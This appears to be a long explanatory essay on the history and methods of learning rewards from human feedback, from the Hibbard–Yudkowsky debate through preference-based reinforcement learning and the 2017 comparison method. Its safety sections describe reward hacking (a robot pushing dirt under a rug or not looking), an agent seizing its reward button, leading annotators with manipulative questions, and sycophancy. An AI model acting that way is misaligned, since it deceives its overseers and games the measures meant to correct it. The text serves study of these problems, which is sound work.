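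This kind of feedback can become misleading as the agent improves. Praise for the slow route, for example, is useful only while the dog is performing badly. If engineers fitted one reward model to feedback from both stages, the scores of 4 and −4 would average to zero, which would hide what the trainer meant each time.

### Do annotators' standards move with the model?

If annotators grade chatbots in the same way, someone used to a weak model will give a middling answer a higher mark than someone used to a strong one would. Ratings collected over several versions of a model would then be on different scales. Pairwise comparisons partly avoid this problem, because an annotator who becomes equally stricter towards both answers will still choose the same winner.

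The protection is incomplete, because in the study by Dandekar and colleagues, preferences between behaviours also depended on what people believed about the agent, though perhaps for a different reason. Someone who trusts a car on a cliff road is predicting how the trip will end, whereas the virtual dog's trainers were apparently rewarding improvement.

Shifting standards could also explain some of the inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found for identical chatbot exchanges, but careless scoring would produce similar data. Neither study followed the same annotators as a model improved, so the evidence for a recurrence is suggestive at best.

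Researchers could adapt the virtual-dog experiment to test whether comparisons avoid the influence that earlier answers have on ratings. They would show some annotators a series of poor answers and others a series of excellent ones, then ask everyone to rate the same two middling answers and choose between them. If the ratings differed between the groups but the choices did not, comparisons would be an adequate remedy.

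### Judging finished behaviour

In RLHF, annotators usually judge finished answers instead of live behaviour. Christiano and colleagues separated judging from acting to save human time, which also removed some of the problems with earlier methods.

Annotators can read at their own pace, so engineers no longer have to guess which split-second action a reward refers to. A similar problem remains, because a single judgment of a long answer does not show which sentence was responsible for it. Annotators also can no longer use rewards to hint at the next action, since the answer is already complete.

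Like Cobot's users who gave no feedback, people who don't press ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons may be content, bored or busy. Paying annotators to judge every item they receive removes this ambiguity.

The surplus of praise disappears when annotators compare answers, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. A generous annotator and a harsh one can therefore produce the same data. If annotators rated finished answers one at a time, they could be just as generous as Sophie's teachers.

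The loops persisted even when nobody gave rewards while the agents acted. In the first of Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments, the 19 reward models were complete before new agents began to train on them, and at a discount factor of 1 every agent still failed. A chatbot normally gets a single reward at the end of an answer, so it cannot increase its reward by going back and forth along the way. The problem can still arise when a reward model scores every step of an agent's long task.

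## How AI safety researchers arrived at human feedback

The Mountain Car agents that learned to collect praise wasted a few hundred simulated steps. From about 2000, a few writers and computer scientists asked what harm the same mistake would do in a machine more capable than its makers. They had no such machine to test, so they used thought experiments and, later, proofs.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

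Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics restrict what a robot may do. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote that he thought no such laws would work, because they are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He proposed giving machines values that would guide their learning instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into a more capable machine as its permanent source of reward. Hibbard also warned against using a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

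The last two steps of RLHF have the same structure as Hibbard's proposal, but his recogniser would detect how people feel, whereas an RLHF annotator says which answer is better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, thought the plan would be fatal. Hibbard (2003) quotes an early version of his objection in a mailing-list reply. The objection was that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could get them from vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and that the plan would appear to work until the machine was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that any intelligent mind builds a model of the world and would come to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple pleasure in its mother's warmth and voice develops into love for her.

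Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied that a machine able to do this would recognise human expressions better than people do. *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard's summary of the dispute, calls the scenario contradictory because it supposes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

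Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine does whatever its training code makes it do, without reading the code to work out what the programmers meant. While the machine is weak, it cannot make microscopic smileys, so nobody marks one as a mistake. Once it can make them, it can make so many that people's frowns count for little.

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* illustrates the point with training data in which three smiles are marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are marked as negative. "Count human smiles" fits these data perfectly, but so does "count anything shaped like a smile". The machine can easily distinguish a microscopic smiley from a human smile, but the examples don't determine whether the difference matters. The essay compares this to a story, possibly untrue, about an army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with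 tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead.

Hibbard's best reply, made in a later message, was that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do, and people overwhelmingly agree that a smiley is not a human. By then he had also changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, instead of having the recogniser fixed in advance. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine could manufacture signs of agreement too.

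Language models have since made Hibbard's side of the argument more plausible. A current chatbot would answer no if asked whether a microscopic smiley is a happy person. But that knowledge does not ensure that the reward is right. A language model may be able to identify flattery and still receive a high score for it, because the score comes from a reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons.

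*Magical Categories* ends with a different failure, in which even a machine that recognised human smiles perfectly could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the machine would similarly modify people to make them easier to satisfy, but he still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken. Better training examples could correct a recogniser that mistakes smiley faces for human smiles, but they would not stop a machine from changing the people it was supposed to please.

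### Dewey's agent that is unsure of its goal

Hibbard credited the point about modifying people partly to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes as the first formal treatment of the alignment problem. Dewey objected to building a powerful agent that maximises a reward signal, because it would choose whatever actions lead to the largest total reward, regardless of how the signal is produced. If a button delivers the reward, the agent does best by taking control of the button.

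*Value learning* summarises Dewey's alternative, an agent that considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability. Each function scores a complete history of what the agent has done and observed:

value of an action = Σ P(*h* | action) × Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

The first sum is over every history *h* that might follow the action, and the second is over every utility function *U*, weighted by its probability given that history.

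*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone whose correct utility function depends on whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to home, and a delivery is worth 10 in the right place and nothing in the wrong one. Flying straight to the customer's home has an expected value of 7. If asking first reduces the value by 1 but always gets a correct answer, it has an expected value of 9, so the drone should ask. Suppose the customer also has a "received" button. A drone that maximises button presses could press it and keep the sandwich. Dewey's drone would gain nothing by doing this, as long as it treats a press as evidence of a delivery and accounts for having pressed the button itself. Similarly, some of the virtual dogs in Ho and colleagues' experiments collected praise, while others used it to infer what the teacher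 wanted.

However, the agent still needs a rule for updating its probabilities, and a bad rule brings the problem back. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examined when an agent that learns its values has a motive to influence what it learns. Suppose an assistant thinks the user is equally likely to want an easy job, worth 10 when done, or a hard one, worth 4. Doing the wrong job is worth nothing. If the assistant takes every answer at face value, it can expect an average of 7 from asking an honest question, but 10 from asking a leading question that always gets the answer "the easy one".

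*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. An assistant with such a process would give no weight to the answer to its leading question. It would still assign a probability of one half to the user wanting the easy job, so doing that job would be worth 5, and the honest question would be the better choice.

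### One behaviour, several rewards

Dewey left open how an agent should learn which utility function is right. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had already suggested using observed behaviour as evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is the best possible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour given a reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving to explain the appeal. Nobody wants to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but there are plenty of drivers to observe.

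The difficulty is that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a bedroom, a hall and a study are in a row, and a person always walks to the study and stays there, wherever they start. The table shows four sets of per-minute rewards for the three rooms. All four fit this behaviour if each minute counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| Bedroom | Hall | Study | If someone locks the study |
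|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | either room will do |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | the person prefers the bedroom |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | the person prefers the hall |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either room will do |

In the second row, for example, staying in the bedroom forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Walking to the study is worth 0.5 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.6, so the person leaves the bedroom even though they like it. A robot that learned the third row instead would take this person to the hall when the study was locked.

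Ng and Russell proved that a reward fits the observed behaviour if, in every situation, following that behaviour is worth at least as much as doing something else once and then returning to it. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the rest, they favoured rewards that put the observed action well ahead of the next best one, and rewards that were small and mostly zero. In the example, these preferences would rule out the last row and favour the first. The first row is a sensible guess, but nothing the person did supports it over the second or third.

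More observation would help, since someone could lock the study and see where the person goes. Pairwise comparisons make this easier because an annotator can compare an afternoon in the bedroom with one in the hall without anybody locking a door. Annotators can also judge behaviour they could not produce themselves. The Gradient points out that people can easily tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, though almost nobody could specify how its joints should move.

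### People who make mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming that the person acts sensibly. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*) = *π*, and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

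Any reward at all can fit, given the right planner. The person who walks to the study might:

- like the study and plan well
- hate the study and reliably choose the worst option
- want nothing, and walk there regardless

Observing more situations does not resolve this ambiguity, unlike the one between the bedroom and the hall, because each explanation can predict the same behaviour in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever a helpful robot does, there is some possible reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

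Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that choosing the simplest does not help. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so an explanation in which a person hates everything they choose is about as simple as one in which they like it. An explanation in which the person wants nothing is simpler still, because it needs little more than a record of the behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine.

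Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations of human behavior are among the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and give examples to support this. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these assumptions, which would explain why they often agree about one another's motives.

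The students who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot are a real example of this problem. They may have preferred the safe bet and made mistakes when pricing, or preferred the long shot and put too much weight on the odds when choosing, and their answers fit both explanations.

RLHF makes a normative assumption too. Later work on inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model. Under this assumption, people make random errors, but any consistent choice reflects a preference. If annotators regularly choose the more flattering answer, the reward model therefore learns flattery as a preference, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot show whether the annotators wanted flattery or failed to notice it. Designers could give more weight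 to judgements made after checking the facts, but that is another assumption about which judgements to trust.

### Teaching as a game for two

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person who acts as if the robot were not there. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors saw two problems with this, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates with the example of making coffee. A robot that adopts the person's reward as its own might learn to drink coffee instead of making it. A robot that only watches an efficient demonstration also misses what it could have learned from someone trying to teach it.

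*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed an alternative, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both players gain when the human's goals are met, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

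Suppose a person prefers oat milk, but the robot thinks they are equally likely to prefer cow's milk. The cow's milk is already open, so using it for their own cup is worth 5 to the person, but the robot learns nothing from that choice. Fetching the oat milk takes some effort, so it is worth only 3, but it shows the robot which milk they prefer. The robot then makes ten more cups, each worth 1 with the right milk and 0 with the wrong one.

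- using the open milk: 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10
- fetching the oat milk: 3 + 10 × 1 = 13

Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proved that the demonstrations that would be best for a person acting alone are not generally best in the two-player game with a robot. For example, someone who prefers oat milk should use whatever is open when making a single cup, but should fetch the oat milk when teaching a robot. The researchers also showed how to turn the game into a planning problem for one agent that cannot observe everything it needs to know.

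*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that such teaching may be hard in practice. The person has to think about both the task and how the robot learns, and may find it easier just to demonstrate a complicated job well. The robot also needs an accurate model of how people teach, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the game. Sophie's algorithm had no such model and misinterpreted the rewards that people gave for an empty bowl.

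RLHF avoids part of this difficulty by separating teaching from everyday life. Annotators are there only to provide information, not to complete a task of their own such as making coffee.

### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper on training agents from comparisons, questioned whether a safe agent needed a goal of its own. His 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, so Hugh rarely has to rate an action himself. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

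The design limits what Arthur can do. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that looked good to Hugh, even if a stronger player would see that they were bad. Christiano hoped to reduce this limitation by giving Hugh more time, assistants and eventually help from earlier versions of Arthur. In return for the limitation, he expected mistakes in the design to do less harm. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work but would not pursue a distorted goal against Hugh's wishes.

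Arthur also should not try to manipulate Hugh, because he asks how Hugh would rate an action and ignores any effect the action might have on how Hugh rates actions. TAMER avoided walking in circles for a related reason, since it ignored future praise. A chatbot rewarded for a single answer is fairly close to this design, but an agent rewarded for the outcome of a month's work is much further from it, because it has many opportunities to influence the people who will judge it.

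Hugh's ratings should also reflect how bad each outcome is. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to take a detour or drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that turns out best and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. Pairwise comparisons made with hindsight could lead to the same mistake as the 0-or-1 ratings, because they record which outcome was better but not by how much.

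Christiano's biggest doubt was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goals forming inside it. He accepted that an agent selected for earning approval in tests might not seek approval in general, just as people don't reliably maximise their number of children. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection. Christiano described it in a comment under a related essay on Arbital: a system trained to predict human approval might generalise in its own way about what people approve of, with disastrous results when it acted on those predictions.

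### Two of the concrete problems

Even an imaginary Hugh would need a lot of resources to think at length about every action. In 2016, Christiano proposed a version of the problem that researchers could test, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of its attempts but must try to do well in all of them. It therefore has to learn from the other attempts too, for example by finding easily measured signs that tend to accompany a high reward.

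Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Dario Amodei and others. The paper turned worries about future machines into research questions about an imaginary cleaning robot. Two of its five problems bear directly on human feedback. One is how to prevent reward hacking. A robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess, for example, could earn its reward by not looking instead of cleaning. The other, scalable oversight, is how to make the robot respect parts of the goal that are impractical to check often.

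Solving one of these problems can worsen the other. Suppose the owner can inspect only one room in a hundred. For the other 99, the robot needs a measure that doesn't depend on the owner, such as how much dirt its camera can see, and it can score well on that by pushing dirt under a rug. A reward model is a more sophisticated measure of the same kind, and a policy can exploit its errors too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that rewards learned from feedback avoid the most obvious errors of handwritten ones but can still lead to reward hacking, even in simple environments.

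### The 2018 case for reward modelling

Jan Leike and co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, brought these ideas together in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They briefly reviewed the earlier history, naming Asimov, Norbert Wiener, Yudkowsky and Dewey, among others, but not Hibbard. They cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a refinement of Dewey's formal treatment. They also cited Knox and Stone's experiments and Akrour's work on comparisons as ways for people to tell an agent what they want.

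"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) bases its case on two assumptions. First, a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and machine learning had already succeeded with concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what a cat looks like. Second, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. A person who judges results could therefore train an agent to do better than they can, while a demonstration can teach only what the demonstrator knows how to do.

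Leike and co-authors also argued that a suitable reward must exist. If an agent can behave acceptably at all, a function that pays out only for acceptable behaviour would do. They conceded that this does not mean a model could learn the function from a realistic amount of feedback. They listed five challenges:

- people may not be able to give enough feedback
- the agent may reach situations unlike those in the training data
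- the agent may exploit errors in the reward model or interfere with the system that calculates the reward
- some mistakes are too serious to allow even once during training
- the agent may fail to learn the right behaviour from a correct reward

They described exploitable errors as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. One of their remedies was to keep collecting feedback during training, because early experiments had shown agents exploiting reward models that were no longer updated. Hibbard had replaced his fixed recogniser for a similar reason, to keep up with a changing world.

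However, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that an agent can try to change the feedback it receives during training. A chatbot, for example, might learn to persuade its annotators. An agent cannot influence the answers behind a finished reward model, but errors in that model go uncorrected, so designers have to weigh those errors against the risk of manipulation.

The second assumption fails where people cannot judge the result, as with a long computer program or a change to an ecosystem. For these cases, Leike and co-authors proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person might use one assistant to summarise the plot and others to check the grammar and character development. People would also train each assistant by reward modelling.

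It is unclear whether errors would build up across levels. If each level kept 95% of what the user cared about and nothing restored the rest, ten levels would keep only about 60%. Leike and co-authors hoped that agents could catch one another's mistakes, but left this as an open question. They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, which Coyne tries to answer with three roles for annotators. They studied one agent with one user, whereas a company's reward model pools the preferences of many people.

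### Did RLHF make AI safer?

Safety researchers had helped develop RLHF, which became part of a very successful product, ChatGPT, and some of their colleagues thought this had done more harm than good. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to evaluate what it does and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could make much progress on these problems. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF makes AI safer.

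The main criticism of the work was that it made AI more useful, which attracted investment and sped up development. One critic commenting on LessWrong thought it plausible that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of investment, and guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total. RLHF deserves only part of the credit for ChatGPT, since, as a commenter pointed out, earlier chatbots had been built on much weaker language models.

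Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden what language models could do, leading to a more sudden change later. This argument depends on whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter on the Alignment Forum thought they would, since the team behind ChatGPT was already focused on reinforcement learning and would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good. If so, the safety researchers deserve less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for any safety gains from RLHF.

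Other critics doubted that the method improves safety even when it works as designed. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes the complaint that RLHF rewards whatever people find convincing and agreeable, whether or not it is true. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* says the method has new capabilities and "many old problems", and calls for more openness about how companies deal with those problems.

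Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears more on this complaint than on the argument about investment. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update supports the critics about users' approval, but OpenAI also credited the main reward signal with restraining sycophancy, so human feedback may have both contributed to the problem and limited it. Christiano had assumed that people would find consequences hard to evaluate, but the inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues reported in 2026 suggest that some judgements are unreliable even when there is almost nothing to evaluate, as with a simple greeting.

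## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour, 2011 to 2018

Safety researchers wanted machines to learn goals from people because a badly written goal could be dangerous. Other researchers wanted this because rewards are hard to write. In 2009, a team that used reinforcement learning to plan simulated chemotherapy had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the death of a patient. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues called the −60 "rather arbitrary" in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), and the 2009 team had itself noticed that such choices strongly influenced its results.

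Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on judgements that one outcome is better than another. For example, a doctor can judge that survival is better than death without giving either a numerical reward. The first methods appeared in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues built on them in 2017.

### Three things to learn from a comparison

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, sort the methods by what the program learns. Suppose a judge watches two attempts at Mountain Car and prefers the one where the car rolls backwards before climbing. From this comparison, a program could learn:

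- **a policy**, by favouring policies that would produce attempts like the preferred one
- **a preference relation**, which says which action is better in each situation, such as reversing instead of accelerating at the foot of the hill
- **a utility function**, which gives every attempt a score, so that the program can then look for a policy that scores well

RLHF usually takes the last of these routes, with the reward model as the utility function.

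The methods also differ in what the judge compares. Comparing single actions makes the program's job easy, since it only has to pick the preferred action in each situation, but the judge has to foresee where each action will lead. Whole attempts are easier to judge because the outcome is visible. The program then has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of actions led to the preference, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

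### Learning the policy directly

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), assumed that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever behaviour looks more like it. Their program starts with a probability for every possible policy and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a starting situation and draws two policies at random, favouring the more probable ones.
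2. It runs both policies from that situation for a short time. If the two clips differ enough, it shows them to the judge.
3. The judge says which clip is closer to the intended behaviour.
4. The program raises the probability of policies that would behave like the preferred clip and lowers the probability of the others.

After the last question, the program returns the most probable policy it has found. Step 4 uses a formula much like Thurstone's:

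P(judge prefers clip 1) = Φ((*d*₂ − *d*₁)/*σ*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the average distances between each clip and what the policy would have done from the same start, *σ* allows for mistakes, and Φ uses the normal curve to convert the result to a probability. Suppose policy X's average distance is 1 from the preferred clip and 2 from the other, and policy Y's distances are reversed. With *σ* = 1, the judge had an 84% chance of giving this answer if X is the target and a 16% chance if Y is. If the two policies were equally probable before the answer, X now has a probability of 84%, and a second answer of the same kind would raise it to 97%.

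Wilson and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-jointed robot and balancing a bicycle. A program judged the clips by how close they were to a good policy that the researchers had designed by hand, and it made random errors when two clips were about equally close. On Mountain Car, 50 carefully chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The two-jointed robot needed only about 25 random comparisons, so choosing them carefully could not help much.

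These tests favoured the method because the simulated judge chose between clips as the learning program assumed it would. A person might prefer a clip for reasons unrelated to its distance from an ideal. Wirth and colleagues also point out that a sensible measure of distance is hard to define for many tasks. For a bicycle, for example, someone has to decide how many degrees of lean count as much as one degree of steering.

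### Learning which action is better

Fürnkranz and colleagues took the second route. They had published a preliminary version, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), with Weiwei Cheng as first author. Their program improves a policy in rounds:

1. It takes a sample of situations.
2. In each one, it tries every available action and then follows the current policy to the end. It does this several times, because chance affects the outcome.
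3. It compares the results for each pair of actions. If one action does reliably better, it records that preference for that situation.
4. It trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions to predict the preference in new situations.
5. The classifiers vote, and the action with the most votes in each situation becomes the new policy.

Suppose the car can reverse, coast or accelerate. In some position, the classifiers give reversing a 0.8 chance of being better than coasting and a 0.6 chance of being better than accelerating, and give coasting a 0.3 chance of being better than accelerating. Reversing gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 votes, accelerating gets 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and coasting gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the car reverses.

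An older version of this procedure learned from a situation only if one action was clearly better than all the others. That wastes a lot of simulation when several actions are about equally good. In a pole-balancing task with three actions, the older version could use 59% of the situations and the new one 74%. With nine actions, the figures were 27% and 78%.

For chemotherapy, Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the 2009 team's scores with a rule for comparing treatments. A treatment that the simulated patient survives is better than one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if neither the worst toxicity during treatment nor the tumour size afterwards is greater than under the other. Otherwise the treatments are incomparable, and the program learns nothing from the pair. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy led to a significantly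 lower death rate than random doses or any of the four constant doses.

Being able to leave a pair undecided is an advantage over a single score, which has to rank every treatment. But the method needs many judgements. Four doses make six pairs, and the program compared each pair ten times, for a total of 60 comparisons for one patient at one moment. This was practical only because a program applied the rule.

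### Learning a score for a whole run

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on swarms of small robots. The desired behaviour is defined for the swarm as a whole, so nobody can say what reward each robot should receive or demonstrate what it should do, but a person can watch the robots and say whether they are doing better than before. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour et al., 2011) describes a method in which a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program uses the rankings to estimate the value of new policies. The paper tests the method with one robot in a maze and with two robots interacting.

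*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings needed. The robot groups its sensor and motor readings into clusters, such as "close to a wall and turning", and describes each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster. A run's score is a weighted sum of those shares. If being close to a wall has a weight of −0.5 and moving freely has a weight of 1, a run split equally between the two scores 0.25, while a run that spends 20% of its time close to a wall and 80% moving freely scores 0.7.

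The expert compares each new run with the best one so far. A ranking support vector machine, the kind of algorithm that Joachims had trained on search clicks, then fits the weights. To choose the next run, the program estimates how good the new run would be if the expert preferred it, and how good the old one would be if the expert did not. It then looks for a policy that makes the combined value high. This favours promising runs whose value is still uncertain.

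*APRIL* needed about 15 comparisons to do as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's demonstration. The tasks were Mountain Car and a version of the chemotherapy simulation. A program again made the comparisons. On Mountain Car, it chose the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the run that got closer.

| Method | What it learns | Comparisons | Judge |
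|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | a policy | about 25 (two-jointed robot), 50 chosen (Mountain Car) | program with a target policy |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | which action is better | 10 per pair of doses in each situation (chemotherapy) | rule applied to simulated results |
| *APRIL* | a score for a run | about 15 (Mountain Car and chemotherapy) | program that made no errors |

None of these tests used a human judge, so they show that comparisons can contain enough information to train an agent, but not that people can supply that information. The tasks were also small. *APRIL* used neural network policies with 37 or 397 parameters, and it scored a run by the mix of events in it, ignoring their order.

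### What changed in 2017

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on Atari video games and on simulated robots with dozens of moving joints. They took their basic loop from Akrour's group, which fitted a score to comparisons, trained a policy on that score and then asked for more comparisons. They took the use of short clips from Wilson and colleagues. The table lists the main changes they describe.

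| Starting point | Earlier version | Version of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour's group | tasks with four degrees of freedom, or small discrete ones | dozens of degrees of freedom, and games seen as screen images |
| Akrour's group | score is a weighted sum of features | score comes from a neural network |
| Akrour's group | judge compares whole runs | judge compares clips of one to two seconds |
| Wilson and colleagues | both clips start in the same situation | clips usually start in different situations |
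| Wilson and colleagues | preferred clip is closer to a target policy | preferred clip has the higher total reward |
| Wilson and colleagues | judge is a program | judges are people, with a program for comparison |

Christiano and colleagues describe the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded. That does not quite fit *APRIL*, in which the robot grouped its own sensor and motor readings into clusters. Still, scoring behaviour by a weighted sum of the share of time spent in each cluster would have been too simple for a video game.

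Shorter clips made each judgement quicker. The new experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time.

Letting clips start in different situations is more convenient because the researchers don't have to return a game to an exact earlier moment. But one clip may look better only because the agent was already in a better position. The researchers therefore told annotators to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got there. In an Atari game, for example, it should not matter that one agent had more lives left. Wirth and colleagues wrote that no algorithm they knew of could handle runs with different starting points, although their survey included this algorithm. Its results suggest that different starting points were manageable, at least in these tasks.

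### Three processes running together

The 2017 method runs three processes in parallel:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from all the answers so far, or from the latest 3,000 in the Atari games.

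The person can choose either clip, call a tie or say that they can't tell. If they can't tell, the program discards the pair. The processes run at the same time, so the agent keeps practising while the person decides, and the person sees new kinds of behaviour as the agent discovers them.

The predictor gives a reward to every moment, and a clip's score is the sum. The method puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and uses the usual loss, extended to allow for ties:

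loss = −[*μ*₁ ln P(1 beats 2) + *μ*₂ ln P(2 beats 1)]

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and ½ each for a tie. Suppose clip 1 has three moments with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rewards in clip 2 add up to 0. The difference in total reward is 1, so the predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if they choose clip 1, 1.31 if they choose clip 2 and 0.81 for a tie.

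Adding up rewards also lets the method handle credit assignment. A single answer does not show which moment made a clip preferable. But if people consistently prefer clips in which the paddle hits the ball, whatever else those clips contain, the network can best reduce its loss by assigning a high reward to the hit.

The researchers allowed for careless answers by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so even an obviously worse clip has a 5% chance of being chosen. If the predicted rewards of two clips differ by 10 and an annotator picks the worse one by mistake, the loss under the plain formula is 10, and training would distort other predictions to reduce it. With the allowance, the loss is 3.0, the highest it can be for a single answer.

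They also trained three predictors, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the agent received the average of their normalised predictions. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the person those on which the predictors disagreed most.

The agent could have learned about the goal from the environment itself. For example, if a simulated run ends when the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about falling without any feedback. The researchers therefore removed such signals and blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

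### Robots, video games and a backflip

Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm supplied the human comparisons for most of the robot tasks and all the Atari games. They typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The researchers also ran the experiments with comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

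On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, they did slightly better. The program gave all 1,400 answers, so the result doesn't show whether people can improve on a written reward. The agents may have done better because the predictor learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, which gave them earlier feedback.

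Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where they were better. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The written reward had a similar bonus, but that bonus was less useful.

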